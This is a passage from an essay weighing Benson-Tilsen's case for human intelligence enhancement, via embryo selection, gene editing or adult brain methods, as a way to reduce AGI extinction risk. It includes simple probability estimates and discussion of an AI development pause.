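Benson-Tilsen also argues that enhancement is worth speeding up even on fairly short timelines. He estimates that if enhancement became able to prevent a catastrophe in 40 years instead of 50, the risk of extinction would fall by about a percentage point. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any year when it hasn't yet arrived. The chance of no AGI is then 0.9^40, or 1.5%, after 40 years and 0.5% after 50, a difference that matches his estimate.

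The result depends heavily on the annual chance. At 20% a year, which is closer to many of the late-2026 forecasts, the benefit falls to about 0.01 percentage points. A 1 in 10 probability of a lasting halt that cuts the annual chance to 1% would contribute 0.1 × (0.99^40 − 0.99^50), or 0.6 percentage points. Nearly all of the benefit would then come from futures in which people stop AI development for decades. These figures all assume that enhancement is certain to work.

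The second reply is a pause, which Yudkowsky and Soares make part of the plan. Christiano also wants a pause in improving the algorithms behind the most advanced AI, until security and alignment are ready for further progress. But a child conceived now would be little more than a year old after a two-year pause. The pause would have to last about 20 years for embryo selection to supply any researchers, and longer for methods that laboratories haven't yet developed. Benson-Tilsen accepts that a pause or slowdown is the top priority, but he argues that a pause only delays the danger, so people also need something that uses the time to remove it.

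He thinks enhancement might help before any enhanced child grows up, by showing that humanity has another route to the benefits people want from AI. That could weaken the case for taking risks with AGI. This effect is hard to estimate, and companies that expect large profits within a few years may not wait for enhanced children to be born and grow up.

The remaining reply is to enhance adults, who would not have to grow up first. Besides gene editing, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* considers linking distant parts of the brain with electrodes. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and Benson-Tilsen thinks a major effect would probably take more than a million. Today's electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from. He also considers signalling molecules that might restore the brain's childhood ability to learn, though he has looked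 at this idea less closely. He calls common drugs, brain training and good sleep "weaksauce".

He doubts that a strong adult method would arrive sooner than a genetic one. Genetic data from people already alive indicate which variants tend to raise intelligence, but no comparable data exist for treatments of adult brains. Researchers would have to try a treatment, perhaps wait a year, and measure the result with tests whose scores also rise with practice. Many rounds of this could take decades. An adult who gained 30 points would also take years to make full use of them.

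One clear advantage of adult methods is that the people developing them could use early versions themselves, so even a small gain might speed up the next round of research. Benson-Tilsen has said that if someone started a Manhattan Project-scale project to enhance adults, he would probably leave his work on genetic methods to join it.
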